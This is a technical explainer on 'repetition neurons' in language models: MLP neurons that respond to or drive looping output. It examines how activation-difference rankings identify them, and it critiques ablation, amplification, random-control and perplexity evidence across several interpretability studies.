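# Repetition neurons in language models and the effects of ablating them

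## Background: text loops, MLP neurons and ablation

Repetition neurons are individual units in a language model that become more active when its text starts to repeat, or that make repetition more likely. Researchers look for them because language models sometimes get stuck in loops, generating the same word, phrase or list entry again and again. If a small number of units cause these loops, switching those units off should reduce the repetition.

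A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A decoding method then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, printed this output of Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, on the things one might love about one's home:

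> The storage? The garage? The driveway? The driveway? The driveway?

The model had already run through some two dozen features of a house without trouble. It did not get past the driveway.

### Why a loop feeds itself

The driveway text came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Sampling instead draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Greedy decoding gives the same output every time, but it often loops. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had a model from the open Pythia family continue them greedily. The continuations became repetitive 82% of the time.

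In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) made the classic measurements of how repeating a sentence changes the probability a model assigns to its tokens. They trained a 16-layer model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. More copies raised it further, until it levelled off. Even sentences made of random tokens showed the effect, though it was stronger for sentences that had a high probability to begin with.

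They explain repetition using the text "I love oranges. I love". The words "I love" have occurred before, followed by "oranges", so the model can take a shortcut and copy what came next last time. Each completed copy adds another example to follow. Greedy decoding makes the repetition worse because it generates high-probability sentences, which reinforce themselves most.

Human writers almost never produce such loops. Xu and colleagues put the rate of back-to-back sentence repetition at 0.02% in their Wikipedia corpus. But milder repetition is common in human text, and *Repetition In Repetition Out*, by Li, Lan and colleagues, traces the problem to it. They trained copies of GPT-2 on more and less repetitive portions of one corpus. The models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the output was more than ten times as repetitive as the training text.

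Sampling can end a loop at any token, but this becomes less likely as the repeated tokens become more probable. The chance that a loop survives one more copy is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a ten-token sentence with a probability of 0.9 per token, that is about 35%. At 0.99 per token it is 90%, and at 0.999 it is 99%. Most programs also remove less probable candidates before sampling. Top-p sampling keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as are needed to reach a threshold, such as a total probability of 0.9. Once the repeated token alone reaches 0.9, it is the only candidate left, so sampling cannot end the loop at that token.

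In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) measured how often this happens in eleven instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using texts repeated up to 200 times. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the texts, depending on the model, had no exit during the last ten repetitions. Under pure sampling, every text kept one. However, a tiny exit does little to prevent looping. When they let Qwen3-4B generate structured text such as tables and logs at a low temperature (a setting that favours probable tokens) with no trimming, 53 of 360 outputs still looped to the length limit, compared with 59 under the developers' recommended settings.

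Text loops persisted beyond the small models of 2022 and still occurred in released models in 2026. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* that Google's Gemma 4 models loop on long factual lists. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports severe repetition in most large reasoning models, both open-source and closed-source.

Two loops with identical wording can also arise differently. Mahaut and Franzon obtained the same repeating text from Pythia in two ways. One prompt was ordinary prose that happened to lead into a loop. The other already contained the repeating sequence twice, which invites in-context learning, in which a model does a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The repeating tokens had a high probability from the start after the ordinary prose, but after the examples their probability began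 much lower and then climbed steeply. A neuron that matters for one kind of loop may therefore not matter for the other.

### Inside a transformer layer

The models in these studies are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers (18 in Gemma-2B). For each token, a vector called the residual stream runs through the whole stack. Each part of a layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it, so earlier contributions remain unless a later part cancels them. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

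A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. Each of its several attention heads computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, then uses those weights to add a mix of information from their positions to the current token's stream. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what followed it. At the second "love" in "I love oranges. I love", such a head puts its weight on "oranges". Induction heads thus implement the copying shortcut, and Chen and Wang note that researchers usually attribute the self-reinforcement of loops to them. Researchers also study these heads as a basis of in-context learning, so an intervention that stops a model from copying could easily impair a useful ability.

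The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), also known as the feed-forward block. It works on each position separately. In most recent models it has this form:

h = W_down(φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here x is the residual-stream vector after a rescaling step, the three W's are matrices of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The function φ is a fixed activation function, such as GELU or Swish, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The model adds the result h to the residual stream.

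It is easier to see what this does one neuron at a time. An MLP neuron is one entry of the long list inside the brackets. It owns one row of W_gate, one row of W_up and one column of W_down, and for neuron n the computation runs:

- gate output: g_n = φ(w_gate,n · x)
- up value: u_n = w_up,n · x
- gated product: a_n = g_n × u_n
- contribution to the residual stream: a_n × w_down,n

The neuron thus reads two directions in the stream and writes along one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, illustrate this with a neuron whose gate opens when the next token is likely to be a verb, and whose up value measures how strongly the stream already points to the word "review". If both are high, the neuron adds more of "review" to the stream. If the stream points away from "review", the up value is negative and the neuron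 subtracts "review" instead. Gemma-2B has 16,384 gated neurons in each layer and 294,912 in total.

### Two meanings of "activation"

A neuron's activation sounds like a single number, but in a gated MLP the word can mean the gate output g_n or the gated product a_n. Hiraoka and Inui define their neurons as the outputs of the activation function, which, taken literally, is g_n. Lazaridis and colleagues use a_n. (Pythia's MLPs have no gate, so there the question does not arise.)

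For switching a neuron off, the choice makes no difference. If either number is zero, the contribution to the stream is zero. Nor does it matter for scaling, since doubling g_n also doubles a_n. It does matter when a study adds a constant, as Hiraoka and Inui did when they added 1.0 to make neurons more active. Suppose the gate output is 2 and consider two possible up values:

| Up value | Product before | Either set to 0 | 1.0 added to gate output | 1.0 added to product |
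|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| −3 | −6 | 0 | −9 | −5 |

In the first row, both additions change the product in the same direction but by different amounts. In the second row, adding 1.0 to the gate output lowers the product from −6 to −9, while adding 1.0 to the product itself raises it to −5. In general, adding 1.0 to the gate output changes the product by u_n, whose size and sign vary from token to token.

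The same ambiguity affects the search for repetition neurons. One way to choose them is by activation difference, which compares a neuron's average gate output before and after repetition begins. A higher average after repetition begins shows that the gate opens wider, but not whether the neuron makes further repetition more or less likely.

### Interventions and how to judge them

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and observing what changes. For an MLP neuron, researchers usually set its activation to zero while the model generates, or set its column of W_down to zero in the stored weights. Amplification increases the neuron's effect by adding to its activation or scaling up its column. Sign inversion multiplies the column by a negative number, which reverses the direction of the neuron's contribution. Researchers ablate a neuron to test whether a behaviour depends on it,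 and amplify it to test whether a stronger effect is enough to cause the behaviour.

Ablating neurons one at a time can miss their effects, because if two neurons do the same job, removing either one may change nothing. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) points out that testing every group of neurons is infeasible. Gemma-2B, for example, has about 43 billion pairs of neurons alone. Studies therefore rank neurons and ablate those at the top. Some rank them by activity, and others by an attribution score, which multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of a chosen token's log-probability with respect to that activation. This score estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers the token's log-probability, and one forward and one backward pass give the scores for all neurons.

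Any ablation disturbs the model somewhat, so the experiment needs a random control, which applies the same intervention to the same number of randomly chosen neurons, preferably in the same layers. The control can greatly change the interpretation of a result. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) silenced nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B that supposedly govern whether the model makes things up, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. When they silenced random neurons from the same layers, accuracy fell to 48.2%. On these figures, general disturbance accounted for more than half of the small drop.

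Researchers also have to check what else an intervention damages, usually by measuring perplexity. This is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual token of a text. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Li and colleagues randomly hid repeated phrases from attention during training, which cut the share of repeated word pairs in GPT-2's greedy output from 47% to 10% but raised perplexity on real Wikipedia text from 22.0 to 28.3. Perplexity on human text is a poor measure of looping itself, because human text contains hardly any loops.

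Another safeguard is to test the intervention on held-out prompts or random seeds that were not used to choose it. Someone who tries hundreds of edits on the same few prompts will probably find one that works on those prompts.

### Active during a loop, or a cause of it?

The idea of a repetition neuron grew out of the "skill neuron", a term Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*. They worked with RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, and adapted it to classification tasks by tuning a few artificial tokens at the start of the input. For each MLP neuron, they computed its mean activation on such a token, then measured how well they could predict the right label just from whether the neuron's activation was above or below that mean. On one sentiment task, the best single neuron scored 91.6%, nearly the same as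 the whole adapted model at 91.8%. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that repetition neurons are skill neurons whose skill is copying the earlier text.

However, a neuron that predicts a behaviour may not cause it. Lazaridis and colleagues even describe "anti-loop" neurons, for which the attribution score implies that zeroing them would make the looping token more probable. Ablating every neuron that is active during a loop could therefore remove some that suppress it. To test for a causal effect, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the activations of their skill neurons, and accuracy dropped much more than when they did the same to random neurons.

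Ablation does not always confirm the ranking. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts ablation experiments from 2018 in which units that respond selectively to one class of input were no more important than unselective ones, although a later experiment that removed many units together found a mild benefit. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) argue more generally, in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, that the information one can extract from neurons is not the same as the information the model uses.

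The unit whose activation is most informative may not be the one whose ablation does the most harm. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, studied five models that had to copy a domain name or IP address from the prompt. They ranked the same units by how much the activation revealed about the type of prompt, and again by how much zeroing the unit hurt the right answer. The same unit came first in both rankings in only one model. These units were single dimensions of attention heads, so the figure does not carry over directly to MLP neurons, but the reason for doing both tests also applies to them.

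A set of neurons can have a real causal effect on a behaviour without being the only neurons involved. In the work on hallucination neurons, Cavus and colleagues checked 22 selected neurons across three sets of questions and found that 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the method had left out. Rerunning the selection on resampled data gave sets of neurons that overlapped only moderately. For many of the selected neurons, another neuron would probably have worked nearly as well.

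## Finding repetition neurons by comparing activations before and after repetition starts

A simple way to look for repetition neurons is to let a model generate text until it starts repeating itself, then check which neurons became more active when the repetition began. Hiraoka and Inui did this for every MLP neuron in three small English models and one Japanese model. The method produces a ranking of candidates for ablation without using gradients or human labels.

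### Collecting texts that loop

Hiraoka and Inui generated texts with each model. They sampled the first ten tokens from the model's unmodified probabilities and generated the rest by greedy decoding. Sampling the opening makes each text different, and greedy decoding makes loops likely. They kept only the texts that looped and collected 1,000 per model, which took less than two hours on a single graphics card.

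A text counts as looping if the same sequence of ten tokens appears three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. The equal spacing distinguishes a loop from a text that occasionally reuses a phrase. The repeated phrase can be shorter than ten tokens. In the driveway text, for example, a ten-token sequence covers more than two copies of "The driveway?", and the same sequence begins again at every copy. If all three appearances must fit within 100 tokens, consecutive ones can start at most 45 tokens apart, so the test misses loops that repeat longer passages, such as whole paragraphs.

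The onset is the first token of the repeated sequence's second appearance. The first appearance counts as normal text because nothing has repeated yet when the model writes it. Hiraoka and Inui required at least 50 tokens on each side of the onset so that there was enough text to compare.

In one of Pythia's texts, about a recipe, the writer adds a little more pepper, then a little more garlic powder, onion powder, oregano and basil, each in its own sentence. The writer then keeps adding basil. The onset of repetition is the start of the second basil sentence.

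### Calculating the activation difference

For each text x, let s be the position of the onset. The "normal" window is the r tokens just before s, and the "repetition" window is the r tokens starting at s. Hiraoka and Inui used r = 30. They ran the model over the text and recorded f(x, m, n), the activation of neuron n when the model reads the token at position m. With |X| for the number of texts, the two averages and their difference are:

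- normal mean: a_n = (1 / (|X| · r)) · Σ_x Σ_m f(x, m, n), with m running from s − r to s − 1
- repetition mean: ā_n = (1 / (|X| · r)) · Σ_x Σ_m f(x, m, n), with m running from s to s + r − 1
- activation difference: Δ_n = ā_n − a_n

With 1,000 texts and 30 tokens per text, each mean covers 30,000 activations. The neurons with the largest Δ_n are the repetition neurons, and the researcher chooses how many to include.

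This example uses invented numbers and a single text, "I love oranges. I love oranges." With a window of r = 4, the four tokens of the first sentence are the normal window and the four tokens of the second are the repetition window.

| Neuron | Activations before the onset | Activations after the onset | a_n | ā_n | Δ_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
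| B | 6.0, 9.0, 7.0, 8.0 | 8.0, 10.0, 8.0, 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The ranking is B, A, C, so a researcher keeping two neurons would keep B and A. Neuron C is excluded because it becomes less active during repetition. However, a neuron whose activity falls could also matter, perhaps because that activity had kept the model from repeating itself.

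A later paper, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), uses the same score, Δ_n, with the same window length and again 1,000 looping texts per model. Any weakness in Δ_n therefore affects which neurons both studies identify.

### Which neurons rank highest

In all four models, only a small number of neurons had a very high Δ_n. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that a limited number of neurons are active exclusively during repetition. But a high Δ_n does not show that a neuron is active only during repetition, since neuron B in the example ranks first and was already highly active before repetition started.

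They also plotted the activations of the top four neurons in Gemma-2B at each token, averaged over the 1,000 texts. The activations kept rising after the onset as the repetition went on. Xu and colleagues found that the probability of a repeated token also rises with each copy. The neurons could contribute to that rise or just react to it.

To see where repetition neurons lie, Hiraoka and Inui counted how many of each model's top 0.5% of neurons were in each layer. The table lists the sizes of the three English models, the number of neurons in the top 0.5%, and the number each layer would hold if these neurons were spread evenly.

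| Model | Layers | MLP neurons | Top 0.5% | Even share per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 18 | 294,912 | 1,475 | 82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 327,680 | 1,638 | 51 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 28 | 229,376 | 1,147 | 41 |

The repetition neurons were distributed very unevenly across layers. In every model, the last layer held the most, with a second, lower peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui also mention peaks in the early layers when they compare the neurons with attention heads.

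The 0.5% cutoff is a choice, so Gemma-2B gets 1,475 repetition neurons whatever its activations look like. The method would label the same percentage of neurons in a model that never looped. The data determine only which neurons are selected.

Hiraoka and Inui varied both settings of the method in Gemma-2B. Using between 50 and 5,000 texts hardly changed how the repetition neurons were distributed over layers. They take this to mean that a small dataset yields a similar set of neurons. That is plausible, but two sets can have the same number of neurons in each layer and still share few of them, so counting the shared neurons would be better evidence.

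The window length, r, mattered more. In tests with r from 5 to 50, the layer pattern was roughly stable only from r = 15 upwards. Windows of 10 and 15 tokens selected the most effective neurons for suppressing or triggering repetition, but the main experiments used 30. One possible reason is that the window length is fixed while the length of the repeated phrase varies. Thirty tokens hold seven full copies of a four-token phrase but only two-thirds of a 45-token phrase, so the average mixes early and late stages of different loops.

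### The detect-and-copy hypothesis

Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the two peaks reflect two types of repetition neuron. Neurons in the middle layers would detect that a pattern is repeating, and neurons in the last layer would make the model copy it. They point to earlier work that found task-specific neurons mostly in the higher layers, and task-related parameters and internal states often in the middle ones.

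This is a hypothesis about function, which counting neurons per layer cannot test. Hiraoka and Inui list the functional difference between the two groups as an open question. Answering it would require ablating each group separately and comparing the effects.

The structure of a transformer makes part of the hypothesis plausible. A middle-layer neuron can signal to later layers that a pattern is repeating, because its output is added to the stream that they all take as input. A last-layer neuron has no later layers to signal to, so it can affect the next token only through the final conversion into probabilities. But a last-layer neuron that responds to repetition could lower the probability of the repeated token just as well as raise it. The hypothesis also fits poorly with the larger Gemma-7B, where the repetition neurons are mainly in the last layer.

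### Neurons with large activations rank higher

Δ_n is a raw difference, so it depends on how large a neuron's activations are to begin with. In the example, neuron B ranks above neuron A, even though B's mean activation rose by only 13% while A's rose from near zero to ten times its earlier value. B's activations had also already varied between 6 and 9 before anything repeated.

A common remedy is to divide each difference by the neuron's standard deviation, which measures how much its activation normally varies. *Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns from Frozen MLLM* (2026), a study of neurons in models that process video, scales activations this way because their raw values vary widely and the large ones would otherwise dominate. With the standard deviations from the normal window, A scores 0.9 / 0.07, or about 13, and B scores 1.0 / 1.12, or about 0.9, so A now ranks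 above B.

The same problem can distort the count of neurons per layer. Suppose that repetition has no systematic effect on any neuron in Gemma-2B, and that Δ_n follows a normal distribution centered on zero in each layer, with the same standard deviation in the first 17 layers and twice that in the last. The cut-off for the top 0.5% is then about three times the smaller standard deviation. Each of the first 17 layers has about 22 neurons above the cut-off, while the last layer has about 1,095, nearly three-quarters of all the "repetition neurons". Real activation differences probably have longer tails than a normal distribution, which would make the contrast less extreme, but the last layer would still have the most.

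Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, measured the mean absolute activation of all MLP neurons in each of the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on exam questions from 14 subjects. Mean activation was low in the first layers, grew gradually through the middle ones and was higher still in the deep ones, with nearly the same trend for every subject. If the models that Hiraoka and Inui studied behave similarly, Δ_n favours neurons in their later layers.

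In *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, Yang, Kim and Kim (2024) ran a range of models on 512 web texts and recorded the largest activations in each layer. In models with gated MLPs, such as LLaMA and Gemma-7B, they found huge spikes near the first and last layers. These spikes are unlikely to explain the last-layer peak of repetition neurons, because they occur at only a couple of tokens in a text, such as the opening marker or the first line break, and most of these will come well before a loop starts. Yang and colleagues also found no spikes in the ungated Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, yet the smaller Pythia that Hiraoka and Inui tested has a last-layer peak like the others.

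The gradual growth with depth is therefore the more serious concern. It could have inflated the last-layer peak, but by how much is unclear, because both sets of measurements are of the value that enters the final matrix of the MLP. In a gated model that value is the gated product, whereas Hiraoka and Inui averaged the output of the activation function. The middle peak is harder to explain by growth with depth, which should make the number of high-ranking neurons keep rising rather than rise in the middle and then fall. Repeating the layer count with standardised differences would show whether this growth accounts for either peak, and would need no new texts.

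The scale of a neuron's activations may also affect the finding that only a few neurons stand out. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate protein sequences and, like language models, get stuck in repetition. It scores each neuron by the correlation between its activation and a measure of how repetitive the sequence is, a score that does not depend on the scale of the activations. It found no small set of specialised neurons, because the link to repetition was spread over a great many. Protein sequences differ greatly from English prose, so this does not refute the result for language models, but it is a reason to check whether the few neurons whose Δ_n stands out respond unusually strongly to repetition or just have large activations.

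### What the neuron writes

One argument for leaving the difference unscaled is that a neuron adds its raw activation, multiplied by its column of output weights, to the residual stream. If two neurons have columns of equal norm, the one with the larger raw increase changes the stream more, even if that increase is small relative to the neuron's usual variation. Standardising would hide this and favour neurons that barely activate and have little effect.

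Δ_n does not account for the lengths of the neurons' columns, which vary. Suppose that neuron A's column has a length of 3, neuron B's has a length of 0.1, and the activations in the example are the values that multiply these columns. The rise of 0.9 in neuron A then changes the stream by 2.7, while the rise of 1.0 in neuron B changes it by 0.1. In a gated model, Δ_n also leaves out the up value.

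Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, used a score that takes the output weights into account. They studied repetition in 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families and described each neuron in two ways: by its activation, and by its share in what its layer adds to the stream. If c_n is the vector that neuron n adds, and m is the sum of these vectors over all neurons in the layer, the share is essentially

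ν_n = (c_n · m) / (m · m)

The shares in a layer add up to 1. If the layer adds m = (4, 0) and a neuron contributes (2, 1), its share is 8/16, or 0.5. A neuron that contributes (−1, 3) has a share of −4/16, or −0.25, because it opposes the rest of the layer's output. So a neuron can be very active during repetition and still have a share close to zero.

They also standardised the features, but they trained a classifier to tell repetitive passages from others instead of ranking neurons one by one. A penalty pushed the classifier to use as few neurons as possible. Using activations, it needed only 20 to 61 neurons, depending on the model, and was right 97% to 99% of the time in an initial test on held-out passages. Hiraoka and Inui's 0.5% gives more than a thousand neurons in each of the three English models. The two figures are compatible, because such a classifier tends to keep only one of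 several neurons that carry the same information, but they show that the number of repetition neurons depends heavily on how they are selected.

The share ν_n measures whether a neuron agrees with the rest of its layer, but it still doesn't measure whether the layer makes the repeated token more probable.

Activity alone can be very misleading in the last layer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 Small, which control how certain the model is about the next token. These neurons write mostly along directions that the final matrix almost ignores. Their output makes the residual-stream vector longer, so the rescaling step before the matrix shrinks everything else in the vector. This moves the scores of all tokens closer together and makes the model less certain, with little change in which token scores highest.

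Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages from web text, added a second copy after each, and compared activations in the two copies. Hiraoka and Inui made a similar comparison, but with repetition that the model itself had generated. The entropy neurons changed more than any others in the last layer. One of them, neuron 2378, became more active in the second copy. Holding its activation down to its average from the first copy reduced the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy fell by up to 70%, which means the neuron had been making the model less certain about the repeated text.

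This neuron works against overconfident copying, so ablating it could make a loop harder to leave. But if we ranked neurons by Δ_n, we would take the rise in its activation as a sign that it is a repetition neuron, and under the detect-and-copy hypothesis we would then wrongly count it among the neurons that drive copying. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in the last layer of Gemma-2B. It would be useful to know how many of them are among the 1,475 neurons that Hiraoka and Inui selected there.

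### Other differences between the two windows

The repetition window always comes later in the text than the normal window, by 30 tokens on average. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text, whatever its content, and others whose activity depends more on position than on content. The first kind doesn't affect Δ_n, because there are at least 50 tokens before the onset, so the normal window starts at the 21st token or later, when these neurons are already silent. But a neuron whose activation rises by 0.01 per token would get a Δ_n of 0.3 even without repetition.

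An easy control would be to pick arbitrary positions in texts that never loop, treat them as the points where repetition starts, and calculate the same difference in activation. Hiraoka and Inui generated 100 texts without loops for each model, but they used them to test whether amplifying the neurons triggers repetition.

Another difficulty is that the normal window often contains repetition already. In Pythia's recipe text, roughly the last four sentences before the onset fall into this window, and all of them begin "I also added a little more". Many of the other examples that Hiraoka and Inui print build up in the same way, through sentences that share a template and differ in a word or two. A neuron that responds to the template is already active before the onset, so its Δ_n is too low. The score favours neurons that respond once the whole sentence repeats. Neurons that help the model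 enter the loop may be missing from the ranking, although they could be more useful to ablate.

Wang, Yang and colleagues traced this build-up token by token in individual texts. In a representative case, the model's internal state moved from ordinary writing through a lead-in to the repeated phrase and into a region typical of established repetition, where it stayed. Dividing the text at a single onset point cannot capture this gradual change.

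The next token also becomes almost fully predictable inside a loop, so the activation of a neuron that responds to any predictable text would rise too. Passages that are predictable but do not loop, such as the alphabet or a famous speech, would help to distinguish such neurons from those that respond to repetition.

Finally, a high Δ_n does not distinguish a harmful loop from repetition that belongs in a text, like the chorus of a song. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) ran a similar search in Qwen3-8B using sparse features, which are patterns of internal activity that a separate network has learned to pick out. It selected the features whose activation increased most when the model fell into endless repetition. Unexpectedly, the same features also responded to ordinary repetition. The researchers therefore decided against training the model to suppress them, since this could have damaged its ability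 to repeat things when it should. If repetition neurons also respond to both kinds of repetition, ablating them carries the same risk.

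## Switching repetition neurons off and on in small base models

A neuron with a high activation difference might cause repetition, or it might only react to it. To test this, Hiraoka and Inui switched off the top-ranked neurons in texts that looped and made them more active in texts that did not. They used only base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions.

### Switching the neurons off at the onset

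For each model, they generated 100 new looping texts with the same procedure as before. They let the model write each text again, but set the activations of the top-ranked neurons to zero from the onset of repetition onward. They tried different numbers of neurons, did the same with randomly chosen neurons as a control, and counted how many texts still looped.

Ablating the repetition neurons reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25% (25 of 100 texts). Ablating random neurons also removed some loops, but fewer. In Gemma-2B, better settings for the neuron search, particularly shorter windows of 10 or 15 tokens, increased the largest reduction to 35%.

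At the onset, the text contains only one copy of the passage that is about to repeat, so the experiment tests whether the neurons help the model enter a loop. It gives little evidence on whether ablation would stop a loop that has already run for a while. That is probably harder, because the probability of a repeated token rises with each copy. The timing may also explain why short windows worked best. If the first few tokens determine whether a loop starts, the neurons that respond within 10 or 15 tokens matter more than those that respond later.

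Ablation worked on the driveway text, in which Gemma-2B got stuck in a list of home features. When Hiraoka and Inui ablated the top 600 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, the list stopped after the first "The driveway?". The model then wrote "If you're like most of us" and continued in grammatical prose about what people love about their homes.

They think that some of these neurons make the model copy the template "the ___?" and others make it copy the word "driveway". The example can't distinguish the two groups, because the ablation removed the template and the word together. If only the word-copying neurons were off, the list should continue with a new item, such as "The patio?". Ablating different subsets of the 600 neurons could test this.

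The recovered text still contains some copying. It uses the phrase "a million and one things" in two consecutive sentences, first for what readers probably love about their home and then for what they don't like about it. This kind of near-repetition comes before many loops, but no loop follows in the part of the text that Hiraoka and Inui print.

### Making the neurons more active

For the opposite test, they prepared 100 non-looping texts for each model, each 210 tokens long. They then generated the texts again, adding 1.0 to the activation of each chosen neuron from the 51st token onward.

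Amplifying more neurons made more texts loop. Repetition neurons caused more loops than random neurons, but amplifying random neurons also made many texts loop.

The printed example is a Gemma-2B text about kitchen sink drains. Without the intervention, the model generates text saying that a stainless steel drain adds "a touch of class to your kitchen" and is durable and easy to clean, then explaining what such a drain is. With the neurons amplified, the text is the same up to the end of the "touch of class" sentence. The original then continues "It is also very durable", but the amplified version continues "Stainless steel sinks are also very durable and easy to clean", an exact copy of an earlier sentence. After that it alternates between the two sentences.

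If every word and full stop is one token, the amplification began a few words into the "touch of class" sentence. The model therefore finished that sentence before it started to loop, and then copied text from before the intervention. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons encourage the model to copy its earlier output, rather than just favouring tokens that are easy to repeat.

The example supports them, but this text was already close to looping. Even without the intervention, "a touch of class to your kitchen" and "very durable and easy to clean" each appear twice. The amplification only had to change the model's output from "It is" to "Stainless steel sinks are" at one point. A text without such repeated phrases would better test whether amplification can start a loop by itself.

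### How much is general disturbance?

Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the loops from random neurons come from "unstable hidden states", meaning that any disturbance to the residual stream may make a model start to loop. Other experiments support this.

In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied pruning, which removes parts of a model so that it takes fewer resources to run. Width pruning removes attention heads or MLP neurons, and depth pruning removes whole layers. They gave a Llama model 50 tokens of a Wikipedia article, had it generate 200 more, and counted a text as looping if a repeated phrase made up most of it. In a separate test on the unpruned model, they replaced the first two tokens of each loop with other highly probable ones and let the model continue.

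| Condition | Looping texts, greedy decoding | Looping texts, top-p sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 26.6% | 5.9% |
| Width pruned | 63.1% | 12.4% |
| Depth pruned | 63.7% | 15.4% |
| Unpruned, two tokens replaced at the onset | 10.8% | 0.7% |

Pruning more than doubled the share of looping texts, although nobody had chosen the removed parts for their role in repetition. So removing neurons can cause loops as well as stop them, but the pruned models' further training on instructions and answers may account for part of the increase. Hiraoka and Inui's ablation test could not detect new loops because every text in it already looped. Ablating the neurons in the loop-free texts too would show whether the intervention reduces looping overall.

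The last row of the table matters even more for the ablation result, because replacing two tokens ended 59% of the greedy loops without changing any neuron. In the driveway text, the ablated model wrote "If" where the original had its second "The", and that one word took it out of the list. An intervention could therefore stop many loops merely by making the model continue differently at the onset. The two studies used different models and different tests for a loop, so 59% isn't directly comparable with 25%, but a drop of that size does not require special neurons.

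The random control is therefore crucial, but it has weaknesses. Repetition neurons rank high partly because their activations are large, whereas many randomly chosen neurons have activations near zero, so setting them to zero changes little. Ablating the repetition neurons may have stopped more loops partly because it disturbed the model more.

For amplification, the two groups are closer to equal, because adding 1.0 to a silent neuron also changes the stream. This may be why amplifying random neurons had such a visible effect. In a model without gates, adding 1.0 to k neurons adds the sum of their k columns to the stream at every token. If the columns have length ℓ and point in unrelated directions, the sum has a length of about ℓ√k, which for 500 neurons is about 22 times the length of one column. (In a gated model, the up values also scale each column, so the sum varies between tokens.)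 Adding the same vector at every token in the last layer keeps raising the scores of the same words, which could make a text repetitive without any copying. The kitchen sink text does not look like this, since it repeats whole sentences in order.

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used a stricter control. It tried to switch the output language of seven models by adding a vector to the residual stream, and compared the effect with that of random vectors of the same length. In one test on a small Qwen model, Chinese characters made up 99.4% of the output with the language vector and 2.7% with the random vector. A similar control for repetition neurons would remove random neurons chosen so that their removal changes the residual stream as much as removing the repetition neurons does.

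The random neurons used for comparison should also come from the same layers as the repetition neurons. Srivastav found that strong interventions in late layers often led to repetitive or otherwise broken text, even though his vectors were unrelated to repetition. The last layer holds more repetition neurons than any other, so amplifying them concentrates the disturbance where models seem to be fragile, which amplifying random neurons from across the network would not do.

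### The cost in perplexity

Hiraoka and Inui measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to see what the interventions damage. Ablating repetition neurons raised perplexity moderately in the three English models. They consider the increase acceptable because GPT-2 had a perplexity of 18.34 on the same articles in 2019, and they conclude that the neurons hardly affect normal text.

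GPT-2 is an odd baseline because it is older and splits text into different tokens, and a newer model could lose much of its advantage over GPT-2 and still look fine. The relevant baselines are the same model without the intervention and with random neurons ablated. Random ablation did less damage, so the repetition neurons contribute more to ordinary text than an average neuron does, as one would expect if many of them are also very active outside loops.

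Amplification was far more destructive. Amplifying 500 neurons in Gemma-2B (0.17% of its neurons) or 800 in LLaMA-3.2-3B (0.35%) raised perplexity above 100.

Hiraoka and Inui interpret the rise in perplexity as a sign that the models had become more likely to repeat tokens. Perplexity can't show this, because it rises whenever a model predicts human text less well, whether the probability shifts to repeated words or random ones. They could have distinguished the two by measuring how much probability moved to words that had already appeared in the article.

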